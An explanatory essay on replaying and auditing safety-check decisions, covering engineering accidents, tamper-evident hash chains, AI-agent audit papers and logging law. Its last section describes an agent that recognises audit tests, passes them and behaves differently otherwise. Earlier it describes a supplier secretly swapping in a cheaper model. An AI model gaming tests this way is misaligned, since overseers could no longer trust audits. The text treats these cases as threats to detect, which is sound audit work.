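The Ariane 5 engineers first planned to include the real measuring units in simulations of the whole flight, but dropped the idea in 1992. They gave several technical reasons, including that the units were already fully qualified as separate equipment. The Board accepted that the reasons were technically valid, but saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the units for Ariane 5. After the accident, investigators ran the units' software in a simulation with the real trajectory of Flight 501, and it failed in the same way.

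## Reconstructing an incident from recorded verdicts

After the Ariane 5 accident, investigators could reproduce the software failure because they knew the rocket's trajectory. Investigators of a smaller incident can likewise rerun a safety check if its inputs were recorded, and see whether it gives the recorded verdict. Engineers call this replay. If a deterministic check gives a different verdict on replay, the record is incomplete or wrong, or the original computer malfunctioned. A stochastic check can give a different verdict even when the record is complete and correct and the computer worked properly.

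### What a replay needs

The record must contain every declared input: the readings with their order and times, the stored state, the software version and the settings. It must keep the readings at full precision. If the check received 1.601 m and the record keeps only two decimal places, a replay will use 1.60 m and block a movement that the check allowed.

The log should also contain the verdict and the rule that produced it. Investigators can compare the recorded verdict with the replay's result. From the rule, they can tell, for example, whether the check blocked the robot because the gap was too short or because the reading was too old, which would call for different repairs.

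*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes a check on AI agents that issue refunds or change databases. Chen wants two runs on the same inputs to match byte for byte, so the check must receive the time as an input rather than read the computer's clock. It derives the seed for any simulation from the proposed action, the current state and the software version, so the same case always draws the same random numbers. Before comparing two states, the software sorts the rows, rounds decimals to six places and converts times to one time zone so that identical states don't look different. Chen tested the parts separately but had not yet built the test that would replay a whole run and compare every bit.

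The record has to include any reply from outside the system, because the same query may return a different answer later. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up a share price, which will be different tomorrow. In the paper's prototype, a standard record of eight events takes about 1.1 KB after compression, but saved replies and documents can make the total 10 to 100 times larger. A plant's check has much smaller inputs. At ten decisions a second and 50 bytes an entry, the robot's log would grow by about 43 MB a day.

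### The robot's log

Suppose the robot hits a pallet at low speed. Its check runs ten times a second, blocks the robot at 1.60 m, releases it only above 1.70 m and rejects readings older than 0.1 s. The log contains these entries, among others:

| Entry | Time | Reading | Age of reading | Stored state | Verdict | Rule that fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 s | 2.15 m | 0.03 s | moving | allow | gap above 1.60 m |
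| 2 | 10.1 s | 1.95 m | 0.03 s | moving | allow | gap above 1.60 m |
| 3 | 10.2 s | 1.75 m | 0.04 s | moving | allow | gap above 1.60 m |
| 4 | 10.3 s | 1.55 m | 0.03 s | moving | block | gap 1.60 m or less |
| 851 | 95.0 s | 1.65 m | 0.03 s | blocked | block | gap not yet above 1.70 m |

The investigators load the recorded software version and settings, run the check on these five entries and get the same five verdicts. The software therefore applied its rule correctly, so they can move on to the scanner, the rule itself and the brakes. Using a tape measure, they find that the scanner, which has been knocked, reads 0.25 m too long. At entry 4 the true gap was 1.30 m, but the robot needed 1.40 m to stop. By the braking formula, it was still moving at about 0.6 m/s when it reached the pallet.

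Entry 851, recorded after a worker had pulled the pallet back a little, shows why the log needs the stored state. If the investigators replayed the entry with the state "moving", the check would allow motion at 1.65 m, and they would wrongly suspect a software fault.

They can then change one setting and run the check again. Raising the margin from 0.2 m to 0.4 m moves the blocking threshold to 1.80 m. Entries 1 and 2 still give "allow", but entry 3 gives "block". The true gap at that moment was 1.50 m, so the robot would have stopped 0.1 m short of the pallet. A margin of 0.3 m would have made no difference, because the robot covers 0.2 m between decisions and none of its readings on the way in fell between 1.60 and 1.70 m.

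Entry 4 can't be used for the new case, because it describes a robot that was still moving at full speed. From the first changed verdict onwards, the investigators need the braking formula or a simulation. They can also apply the larger margin to the logs of ordinary days to estimate how many false trips it would cause. If the robot passes a shelf at a reading of 1.75 m forty times a day, the larger margin would stop it there each time.

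*DNative-Twin* (2026) proposes the same sequence for AI agents. Engineers first replay a decision in an isolated copy of the system, where a purchase approval cannot place a real order, and then change one input, for example by replacing a successful budget check with a timeout. *TwinCheck* (2026) compared three versions of a rule for replacing an agent's proposed action on 3,665 stored decisions, without rerunning the language model. All three selected the same action every time, so the stored outcomes remained valid for each. Earlier filters had settled all but 71 of the decisions, so the comparison is less extensive than it appears.

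### Re-running and reading back

Software that offers "replay" may recompute the verdict or only fetch the stored one. Fetching the stored verdict cannot reveal an error in the check, because it produces no new result to compare with the original.

Fetching the recorded output is still useful when a proposer samples its words at random, because it may not generate the same text again. In *The Log is the Agent* (2026), replay re-runs the ordinary program code around a language model and, for each call to the model, looks up the recorded response to that exact request. By default, an edited request triggers a new call, so a replay can contain both old and new responses.

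Investigators need to recompute the safety check's verdict. *Faramesh* (2026) re-runs the decision to authorise an action but not the agent's reasoning. In *AgentTriage* (2026), which diagnoses security incidents involving agents, a diagnosis is "replayable" only if a third party with the recorded events and the right version of the rules can reach the same diagnosis without trusting the original analyst or running a language model. If required evidence is missing, the software gives no diagnosis.

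*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a language model asked afterwards why it acted generates a new explanation rather than replaying the original decision. It also advises engineers to store observations, such as a program's exit status, separately from a model's interpretation of them, so that a later reader does not mistake a guess for a measurement.

An investigator who finds "allow" in a log also needs to know whether "block" would have had any effect. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) labels each approval to show whether the system held the action until the approval arrived or only imported a record after the action had happened.

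### Three faults that were hard to repeat

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that could treat patients with X-rays or electrons and relied largely on software to prevent dangerous settings. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes an accident at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986. An operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake, changed the entry to "e" for electrons and turned on the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and indicated an underdose. The patient had actually received a massive overdose, and he died five months later. Simulations done after the accident put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with the 180 his doctors had prescribed.

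Two engineers from the manufacturer, AECL, spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce the message. The centre put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who also received an overdose and died within three weeks.

The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. They found that the fault appeared only when she edited the prescription quickly. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to cause it at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce the fault the next day until Hager told him that the editing had to be fast.

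The cause was in two parts of the program that ran at the same time. One read the prescription and set the beam, and the other turned the machine's turntable to the position for the chosen treatment. If the program marked data entry as complete before the operator had finished typing, her correction still moved the turntable but no longer changed the beam. The beam could then be set for one treatment and the turntable for another, and the software appears to have had no check for this mismatch. Setting the magnets alone took about eight seconds, long enough for a practised operator to make the edit.

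In March, AECL's engineers had the machine and the software but lacked one input, the timing of the keystrokes. A timestamped log of each keystroke could have given them that timing before the second accident. The older Therac-20 had the same error, but Leveson and Turner report that it only blew fuses there because independent circuits kept the beam from turning on.

The second case concerns alarms, which inform people but cannot block anything. On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off electricity to 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The official report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, found that the alarm software of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had stalled while processing an event shortly after 14:14. The operators did not know their alarms had failed. Within an hour and a half, three of the company's high-voltage lines had touched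 trees and shut down.

At 14:41 the main server failed and a backup took over. The alarm program was still stalled when it moved to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians had restarted the main server by 15:08 and saw every process running, but the alarms were still frozen.

GE Energy, which supplied the software, took about eight weeks to find why the alarm program had failed, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). Two processes had gained permission to write to the same data at the same moment, an error called a race condition, and the corrupted data sent the program into an endless loop. The error could occur only within a window of milliseconds, and the software had run for more than three million hours elsewhere without it. GE's team searched about a million lines of code and reproduced the failure only by adding delays to the program while feeding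 it alarms.

A rare event had left the program in a very persistent damaged state. A saved copy of the program's memory might have quickly shown the engineers where it was stuck, but they also needed to know the order of the two writes to explain how it got there. The software was only one cause of the blackout. The task force also blamed FirstEnergy's poor communications, inadequate training and failure to trim trees.

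In the third case, investigators explained one fault completely and the other only in part. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, suddenly pitched nose-down at 37,000 feet, throwing unbelted passengers against the ceiling and injuring at least 110 passengers and nine crew members. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) published its final report, *In-flight upset*, in 2011.

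The aircraft had three units that measured quantities such as airspeed and angle of attack, and one of them had begun to send brief false values, or spikes. The flight control computers normally used the average angle of attack from units 1 and 2. If either value differed greatly from those of the other two units, the computers used an earlier stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked against a single spike, but if a second arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers could accept the false value and push the nose down.

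Because the algorithm was a fixed rule, the ATSB could state exactly which pattern of inputs defeated it, and Airbus redesigned it. Reviews, tests and simulations of the same rule in 1991 and 1992 had missed the weakness. Determinism made the fault easy to demonstrate once somebody knew which inputs to try, but it did not help anyone think of those inputs. This was the only known case in 28 million flight hours.

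The sensor unit's fault was harder to explain. Many of the spikes probably arose when the unit's processor attached the value of one quantity to the label of another, but ATSB investigators could not determine how. They considered software errors, hardware faults, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference, and found each unlikely. A strike by a high-energy particle from the atmosphere remained possible, but there was too little evidence to tell. The unit had worked normally after it was switched off and on, and there were only three known cases in 128 million hours of operation. Without knowing the mechanism, the manufacturer could do little to prevent the fault, so it set out to improve the unit's ability to detect it.

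### Making the record hard to alter

After an accident, the company that holds the log may have reasons to change it. Many systems therefore link the entries in a hash chain. A hash function is a fixed procedure that turns a text of any length into a short number, called a digest. With SHA-256, a common choice, a change to a single character gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In a chain, each digest covers the new entry and the digest before it:

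$$d_n = H(\text{entry}_n,\ d_{n-1})$$

A toy function shows the steps on the robot's log. Starting from a digest of zero, it multiplies the previous digest by 31, adds the new reading in centimetres, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997.

1. Entry 1: 0 × 31 + 215 = 215, so the digest is 215.
2. Entry 2: 215 × 31 + 195 = 6,860, which leaves 878.
3. Entry 3: 878 × 31 + 175 = 27,393, which leaves 474.
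4. Entry 4: 474 × 31 + 155 = 14,849, which leaves 891.

Suppose somebody later changes the reading in entry 3 from 1.75 m to 1.57 m, to make it look as if the check had allowed motion below its own threshold. Recalculating the digest of entry 3 now gives 456 instead of 474. The forger can write 456 into the log, but then the digest of entry 4 must become 333, and every later digest must change too. If the company gave the number 891 to an outsider on the day of the collision, the mismatch reveals the forgery. The toy function is easy to fool, since a reading of 11.72 m in entry 3 would also give 474. A real digest function has no known shortcut for finding such a substitute, and it covers every field of the entry.

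The chain also reveals entries inserted, swapped or deleted in the middle, but it does not reveal that the last entries are missing unless an outsider holds a later digest. A company that controls the whole log can recalculate every digest from the beginning. *AUDITA* (2026) offers two defences. A single operator can publish its digests in a signed public log, which it regularly anchors outside its own systems. If several parties are involved, the operator, suppliers and insurer can each sign every batch, so that none can rewrite the history alone.

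No chain can reveal that a reading was already false when the check received it, so the scanner's 0.25 m error would pass every test. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) notes the same limit in signed evidence, where a valid signature proves who made a statement but not that it is true.

A chain cannot show an action that nobody logged. Rhodes and Kang address this by letting only one component make changes and requiring it to log each change and wait for confirmation before carrying it out. That order suits approvals, but a trip should not wait for its log, because the feed valve has to close even when the disk is full.

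In Rhodes and Kang's tests, software that checks such records rejected every altered record, in 10,000 trials for each type of attack, and accepted every intact one. They acknowledge that the result follows from the construction. It shows that the program works, but the tests did not include attackers who can forge a signature.

A chain shows that nobody edited the record afterwards, while replay shows that each recorded step follows from the one before. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) warns against merging the two into a single audit score. The choice of fields also matters, because a digest that covers incidental details such as annotations will differ between equivalent runs.

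### Replay results for AI agents

Designers of AI agents have begun to report how often replay succeeds. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) reports the largest of these tests. Its software sits between a language model and a company's cloud computers. It checks each proposed action against fixed rules, then compares the model's stated reason with the facts. If the model proposes shutting down a machine because of heavy load, but the machine is at 15 per cent load, the software rejects the proposal.

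He and Yu ran 10,000 simulated proposals, 7,500 routine and 2,500 unsafe. The software blocked every unsafe one. A separate script then reconstructed the 7,500 executed actions from the hash-chained log, and all matched. Hashing and writing the log accounted for 1.2 ms of the 12.4 ms median delay.

The paper reports no replay of the 2,500 blocked proposals, though an investigator trying to understand a false trip needs those entries. Its formula for a log entry includes the system's state at the time of the decision only as a digest. A digest can confirm that a saved copy of the state is genuine, but nobody can recover the state from it, so an operator would also have to keep full copies of the state to compute the verdicts again.

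*Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested how the organisation of a record affects replay, using 44 records of decisions about trading strategies that language-model agents had developed. With an organised record, replay verified all 44. With the same history in one unsorted record, the software recovered 43.2 per cent of the evidence but verified none of the cases. With only the final results, it recovered 27.6 per cent and again verified none. Replay needs all of its inputs, so it often cannot verify a decision from a partial record.

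*Brain API* (2026) recomputed 10 out of 10 decisions from the system's record alone. The record lists the options that the system considered and whether each passed the rules, so an auditor can confirm that the system chose the highest-ranked option that passed. This check relies on the recorded rule results, so it would not reveal a rule that the software had applied wrongly. The record contained answers to all six questions that the designers listed as ones an auditor might ask, while an ordinary log of requests and verdicts contained answers to two.

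Replay becomes approximate when a supplier can change the model without notice. In such cases, *AUDITA* compares the replayed actions with the recorded ones and reports the fraction that agree within set tolerances. A low fraction suggests that the system under test is no longer the one that was recorded. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) describes software that checks, before replay, whether replaying each recorded decision is possible, degraded or impossible, and lists the missing evidence.

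Plant engineers could use this idea with little effort. If the robot's operators replayed a sample of the previous day's verdicts every night, they would learn long before an investigation that the log omits the stored state.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules that apply in Europe require records of automated safety decisions, and each asks for less than a full replay needs.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months. For most systems, the article does not list the fields to log, so it does not explicitly require a record of the exact inputs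 behind each verdict.

The Act as published in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the uses it lists and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. Operators should therefore check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to them.

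From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation requires a machine's control system to log interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale, and to keep this log for five years after each upload. If a machine operates with some autonomy and its behaviour can evolve by itself, the control system must also record data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems and keep them for one year. Both records are meant to let national authorities check whether the machine complies.

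UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers cars that keep their lane and distance without the driver's input. Each car must have a data storage system that records when automated driving starts and stops, when the car asks the driver to take over, and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Every entry has a reason, a date and a time, and investigators must be able to identify the software version that was running. If several events share a timestamp, the record must show their order. The regulation requires protection against tampering but does not require the system to keep camera or radar data, so an investigator can establish when the car asked the driver to take over but cannot rerun that decision from this record.

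## What a replayable record leaves out

After the robot hit the pallet, five log entries and a copy of the software showed that the check had applied its rule correctly. An audit needs a complete record, but that record can include chance events, so stochastic verdicts can be audited too, although some engineers conclude otherwise from successes like this. Even an exact replay does not show how close the robot usually comes to harm, or whether the check's risk estimates are right.

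### Whether an audit needs determinism

In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) argues for determinism using the example of AI agents run by different companies. A supplier declares that its agent uses a certain model and signs each output. The signature proves who sent the output, but the supplier could have produced it with a cheaper or altered model. An outsider can detect the swap by running the declared model on the recorded input and comparing the results. This comparison works only if the output can be reproduced at least approximately. Zhou concludes that software checks cannot verify behaviour that nobody can reproduce.

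Zhou tested nine models from seven providers and scored how closely each model's repeated outputs matched, character by character. The models' scores ranged from 0.169 to 0.987. Outputs from different providers' models scored 0.114 on average when compared with each other, so a replay could hardly distinguish the lowest-scoring model from a substitute.

This argument requires only that somebody can regenerate the outputs, which is possible even when a check involves chance. Zhou's own replay procedure takes a recorded seed as an input. Investigators can replay design C, which simulates 100 futures, in the same way if the log holds its seed. Declaring the seed also makes the check deterministic, so part of the dispute is about what "deterministic" means.

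An auditor can check some verdicts without a rerun. Suppose a check searches at random for a safe braking path and allows motion when it finds one. If it logs the path, an auditor can confirm that the path was clear and long enough, and so that the "allow" was justified, without knowing which software found it. A "block" can't be confirmed this way, because a failed search doesn't prove that no safe path existed.

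### Recording the draw

Engineers can log either the seed or the random numbers. If each of the 100 futures uses two random numbers of 8 bytes, the numbers for one decision take 1,600 bytes, or about 1.4 GB a day at ten decisions a second. An 8-byte seed for each decision adds only 7 MB a day, but the investigators then need a generator that turns the seed into exactly the same numbers. *vVote* (2014) describes a voting system for the Australian state of Victoria whose designers avoided such generators because they feared that small differences between implementations would stop an independent checker from reproducing the sequence.

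A recorded seed does not show whether other seeds were tried first. Where design C allows motion 37 per cent of the time, an operator who wants an "allow" can rerun the check with new seeds, get one after about three tries on average, and log only that run. A replay will reproduce the "allow". Even when the check allows motion only once in 1,000 runs, finding a seed that gives an "allow" takes less than two minutes on average at ten runs a second.

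Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes a verifiable way for airports to pick travellers at random for a search. The agency first commits to a secret number, for example by publishing a digest of it. Somebody then rolls dice in public, and the selection depends on both the dice and the secret. The agency cannot choose a convenient secret after seeing the dice, and once it reveals the secret, anyone can recompute the selection. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll similarly argues that a computerised lottery can make random choices that outsiders can reproduce but operators cannot predict. A safety check that works this way needs an outside party to supply random numbers regularly, and a plan for when a number fails to arrive.

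Even when the seed is honestly chosen and recorded, the explanation of a verdict includes a chance event. After an accident, investigators would have to say that the check allowed the motion because none of the 100 futures drawn from that seed ended in a collision, and that on the same readings it would have blocked the motion 63 per cent of the time. They can estimate that percentage by rerunning the check with other seeds, but they can't say which verdict a fresh draw would have given on the day.

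The engineers also find it harder to decide what to repair. With a fixed rule, they can change one setting, replay the log and see whether the change affects the verdict. With design C, the change may alter how many random draws the simulation uses. That would shift every later draw, and the new verdict would reflect chance as well as the new setting. They therefore have to compare the two settings over many seeds.

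### Two robots that never trip

If a log records only "allow" and "block", a danger can grow for years without appearing in it. Suppose two robots use the same check, which allows motion when the measured distance to the wall is above 1.60 m. At the end of each aisle, robot 1 turns away at 2.10 m and robot 2 at 1.62 m. Both logs show a year of "allow", although at its closest point to the wall robot 1 passes the check by 0.50 m and robot 2 by only 0.02 m.

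The difference matters once something else goes wrong. If the brakes on both robots lose a fifth of their strength, the stopping distance grows from 1.40 m to 1.65 m. The threshold is then wrong for both robots, though both logs still show "allow" every time. At each turn, robot 1 could still stop with 0.45 m to spare, but robot 2 is already too close to stop and depends entirely on the turn.

Distances also reveal trends. Suppose robot 2 began the year turning at 2.10 m and came 4 cm closer each month. The drift would be visible in the distances by spring, but a log of verdicts would show no sign of it until the first block, about two weeks into the next year.

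The remedy is to log the distance to the limit with every verdict, which takes a few megabytes a day. For design A, this means logging the reading and the threshold, and for design B, the risk score. Design C allows motion only when no simulated future ends in a collision, so its collision count is zero for every "allow". Its log should instead contain the smallest gap in any of the 100 futures.

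Chemical companies have long collected this kind of information. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body, counts it as a near miss whenever a plant needs one of its safety systems, even if the system works. Each time the pressure trip closes the feed valve at 10 bar, it would therefore produce a near-miss report. Excursions outside normal operating limits also count. CCPS says a rise in reports can be good news at first, because staff have become better at noticing and reporting problems.

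According to *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care*, fear and workload reduce voluntary reports of near misses more than reports of actual harm. An automatic log avoids that bias, but someone still has to decide which entries matter.

The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program ranks events at US nuclear plants by how much they raised the probability of damage to the reactor core. Hunter's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 of these events, called precursors, for 2015 to 2024. Two of them account for about 65 per cent of the total risk, which the count alone does not show. There was no significant trend overall, but 16 precursors in the last three years involved emergency diesel generators, matching the highest number in the programme's history.

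### Near misses that nobody added up

Good data don't help if nobody analyses them. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. According to a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) analysis reported by Michigan Public (2025), the airport had 944,179 commercial operations between October 2021 and December 2024, and 15,214 events in which a helicopter and an airliner came close. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

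The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* reports that the aviation regulator, the FAA, had safety data showing repeated close encounters but did not analyse them sufficiently or act in time. Gizmodo reported investigators as saying that reviews of near-collisions had looked at one case at a time. Each case had ended without a collision, so there was no accident to explain.

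NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy explained the same pattern in testimony to Congress. Controllers at the airport relied on helicopter pilots to see airliners and keep clear of them, and some pilots had probably come to report traffic in sight before finding it. Homendy (2026) says in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that such gaps between rules and practice can widen if they persist without bad consequences.

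Like a pass-or-fail log, the controllers' conflict alert didn't show which of three methods had triggered it or how severe the conflict was. An estimated 81 to 87 per cent of such alerts are a nuisance, and the alarm was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half hour before the collision. The NTSB recommended alerts that indicate severity.

A system that records distances also produces false near misses. *Roadside LiDAR for Cooperative Safety Auditing at Urban Intersections* (2026) describes software that flags possible near misses using the distance between road users and the time left before they would collide. Human reviewers then check these candidates, because a broken track or a wrong assumption about who is approaching whom can look like a conflict. Collecting this information mainly takes reviewers' time.

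### Explaining one case and checking many

An auditor of a single case tries to find out why the check gave its verdict. *Auditable Agents* (2026) lists what the auditor has to establish: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Design A is the easiest to audit this way because the reading and the threshold completely explain the verdict.

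A statistical audit compares stated risks with what happens over many cases. Suppose 1,000 robots with design B each approach obstacles 100 times a day, and the approaches that the check allows have an average risk score of 1 in a million. Over a year, that is 36.5 million approaches and about 37 expected collisions. If 110 occur, the scores understate the risk threefold. Replaying individual cases would not reveal this, because each replay would return the recorded score. The auditors should also check wet and dry floors separately, since scores that are too low on one and too high on the other can cancel out in the overall average.

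This kind of audit needs a lot of data. One robot making 100 approaches a day would take 27 years to reach one expected collision. Smaller operators have to pool their logs or test predictions of more frequent events, such as how often a robot stops within 10 cm of an obstacle.

Design B also gives no outcomes for the actions it blocks. If it blocks an approach because the estimated risk is 1 in 50,000, nobody learns whether that estimate was right. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) points out the same problem in online advertising, where the highest bidder always wins the auction, so the log has no data on how the losing advertisements would have performed. Statisticians can judge a new rule from an old rule's log, but their methods require that the old rule sometimes chose the alternative. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that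 existing methods fail drastically when the old rule was fully deterministic.

Randomness therefore has an advantage here, because Design C sometimes allows an approach that it would usually block, and the log then records the outcome. If the check allowed such an approach with a probability of 37 per cent, auditors can weight its outcome by 1/0.37, or about 2.7, so that it also represents similar approaches that the check blocked.

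Collecting this data requires the system to take some bad actions. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that choosing actions uniformly at random is the best way to log when nothing is known about the rules to be tested, but that it also selects undesirable actions. A website that does this shows people things they don't want, but the robot may hit somebody. Engineers can instead collect the missing outcomes on a test track with soft obstacles, or randomise only among safe actions. Both methods leave gaps, because a test track differs from a warehouse and trying only safe actions doesn't show what a dangerous one would do.

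| Design | Explaining one verdict | Checking risks over many cases |
|---|---|---|
| A: fixed rule on a reading | Complete, from the reading and threshold | No risk score, but auditors can test the error rate assumed in the margin |
| B: risk score with a fixed threshold | Exact replay, but the score may be hard to explain | Possible for allowed actions only |
| C: random draws, with the seed recorded | Exact replay, but the reason includes a chance event | Possible, including for some actions that the check usually blocks |

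Auditors sometimes combine the two kinds of audit by replaying a sample. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) suggests that audits should sample decisions, replay them, and report how often the replays match and why some don't. The match rate measures the quality of the record, so a useless system can have a perfect match rate. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) gave 32 real credit applications to a small language model at temperature zero. The model repeated every verdict and record word for word, but approved all 32 applications, including 12 that an earlier credit model had denied.

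### When the software has changed

An update can make old verdicts impossible to replay even when the software is deterministic. Han fitted a simple credit model to 5,808 loan records and then refitted it to 7,745 records, without changing the code or the thresholds. The two versions were almost equally accurate, but they gave different verdicts on 23 of 1,937 other applications.

In one of these cases, the old version gave a score of 0.5580 and denied the loan because the score was above the 0.55 threshold. The new version gave 0.5488 and referred the application for review. An auditor with only the new version would get "refer" every time and might suspect someone had altered the record. An explanation from the new version would describe a rule that played no part in the denial. When Han ran the archived old version, it reproduced the original score and verdict.

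The archive must therefore hold every version that has made a decision, together with its settings and the libraries it needs. For a pressure trip, this may be a few files. For a check that depends on particular hardware, it may mean keeping an old computer working and someone who knows how to use it. Old software also has known security holes, so engineers should run it only on an isolated machine. Running old inputs through the current software is still useful for testing that software, but *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) distinguishes this from reconstructing a past decision under the rules of its day.

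A plant cannot archive a model that only the supplier holds. *Pollard* (2026), which describes a system for controlling and replaying AI agents, states that rerunning a hosted model would be a new random experiment, not an exact replay. A plant can avoid this by running the safety check on its own computers, but it may have to do without the newest models.

### What gets kept

A full replay record can take up a lot of storage. The robot's log of distances is small, but a camera that sends ten 1 MB images every second produces 864 GB a day. One remedy is to keep the images for every block and near miss, plus a random 1 in 100 of the rest. The random sample, about 9 GB a day, lets auditors estimate what normal operation looks like. But if somebody later questions an ordinary "allow", there is a 99 in 100 chance that its images were not kept.

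Images also show the people who work near the robot. Engineers can log the distances the software calculated and discard the images, but then nobody can find out whether the software overlooked a person. Encrypting the images and giving the key to an outside body keeps the evidence, but it slows investigations and makes them depend on that body. For some questions, a mathematical proof can replace disclosure. In Zhou's system, an agent's owner can prove that the agent has a valid certificate without revealing its full list of tools. Checking that proof takes 13.8 ms, compared with about 0.1 ms for an ordinary signature.

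Legal exposure can also influence what a company records. If a company logs that robot 2 passes its safety check by 0.02 m and does nothing for a year, the log is evidence that it could have known about the risk. Its lawyers may prefer to log only the verdicts. Regulators can require companies to log the distances, but this takes inspections to enforce. They can also promise not to use near-miss records to prove fault, but this gives up evidence that might have helped an injured person. Deleting logs on a fixed schedule limits legal exposure and storage, but leaves no record for claims that arrive after the deletion date.

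### True readings

Replay starts from the recorded reading, so it cannot show that the reading was correct. Zhou proves a similar result for chains of agents. If one agent is unverifiable, replaying the next proves only that it processed its input faithfully, and the same limit applies to every later agent. The robot's scanner is like the unverifiable agent because the check takes the scanner's reading as input.

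The remedy is to compare a sample of readings with those from a better instrument and run the check on both sets. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) recommends this for robots that use a single camera to decide when to stop for people. An earlier laboratory study had reported no missed dangers, but false positives in 65 per cent of frames. The new paper shows that the earlier study's rule, which ignored how far away a person was, would miss no dangers but stop far too often whenever the sideways measurement was accurate, so a better camera would not have fixed the unnecessary stops.

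Comparing the scanner with a reference instrument may require a laboratory or a closed-off part of the warehouse. The comparison also covers only the days when it is made, so it would miss the effect of a forklift knocking the scanner the next day.

### Tests that the subject can recognise

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose engine software detected the official emissions test, which followed a fixed, published sequence of speeds. The software reduced pollution properly during the test but not in ordinary driving. The test was repeatable, but repeating it only produced the same misleading pass.

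A learned proposer or a replaced model could pass an audit in the same way. Zhou calculates that if an agent passes 50 replay tests, an auditor can be 99 per cent confident that it departs from its declared model on at most about 9 per cent of requests. After 200 tests, the limit falls to 2.3 per cent. The calculation assumes that the test requests come from the same mixture as ordinary ones. If the agent can recognise the tests, it can pass all 200 and behave differently on other requests.

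An auditor can choose tests unpredictably and still let outsiders check the choice. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes the established method. The operator first fixes the pool of records, and then the sample is drawn using a public source of randomness, such as dice or the random numbers published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Election auditors choose ballots this way. The method prevents the operator from cleaning up only the records that will be sampled, and it prevents the auditor from picking convenient ones.

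The operator has to keep every record available, since any of them may be sampled, and a small sample will often miss rare errors. If 1 per cent of 10,000 verdicts are wrong, the chance of including at least one of them is about 40 per cent with a sample of 50 and 95 per cent with a sample of 300.

Surprise tests of the equipment are more disruptive than surprise checks of the log, because testing a shut-off valve may stop production, and stopping and restarting a plant is risky. Engineers can run the tests at random times within periods when the plant can stop safely, but a dishonest operator can then prepare for those periods.
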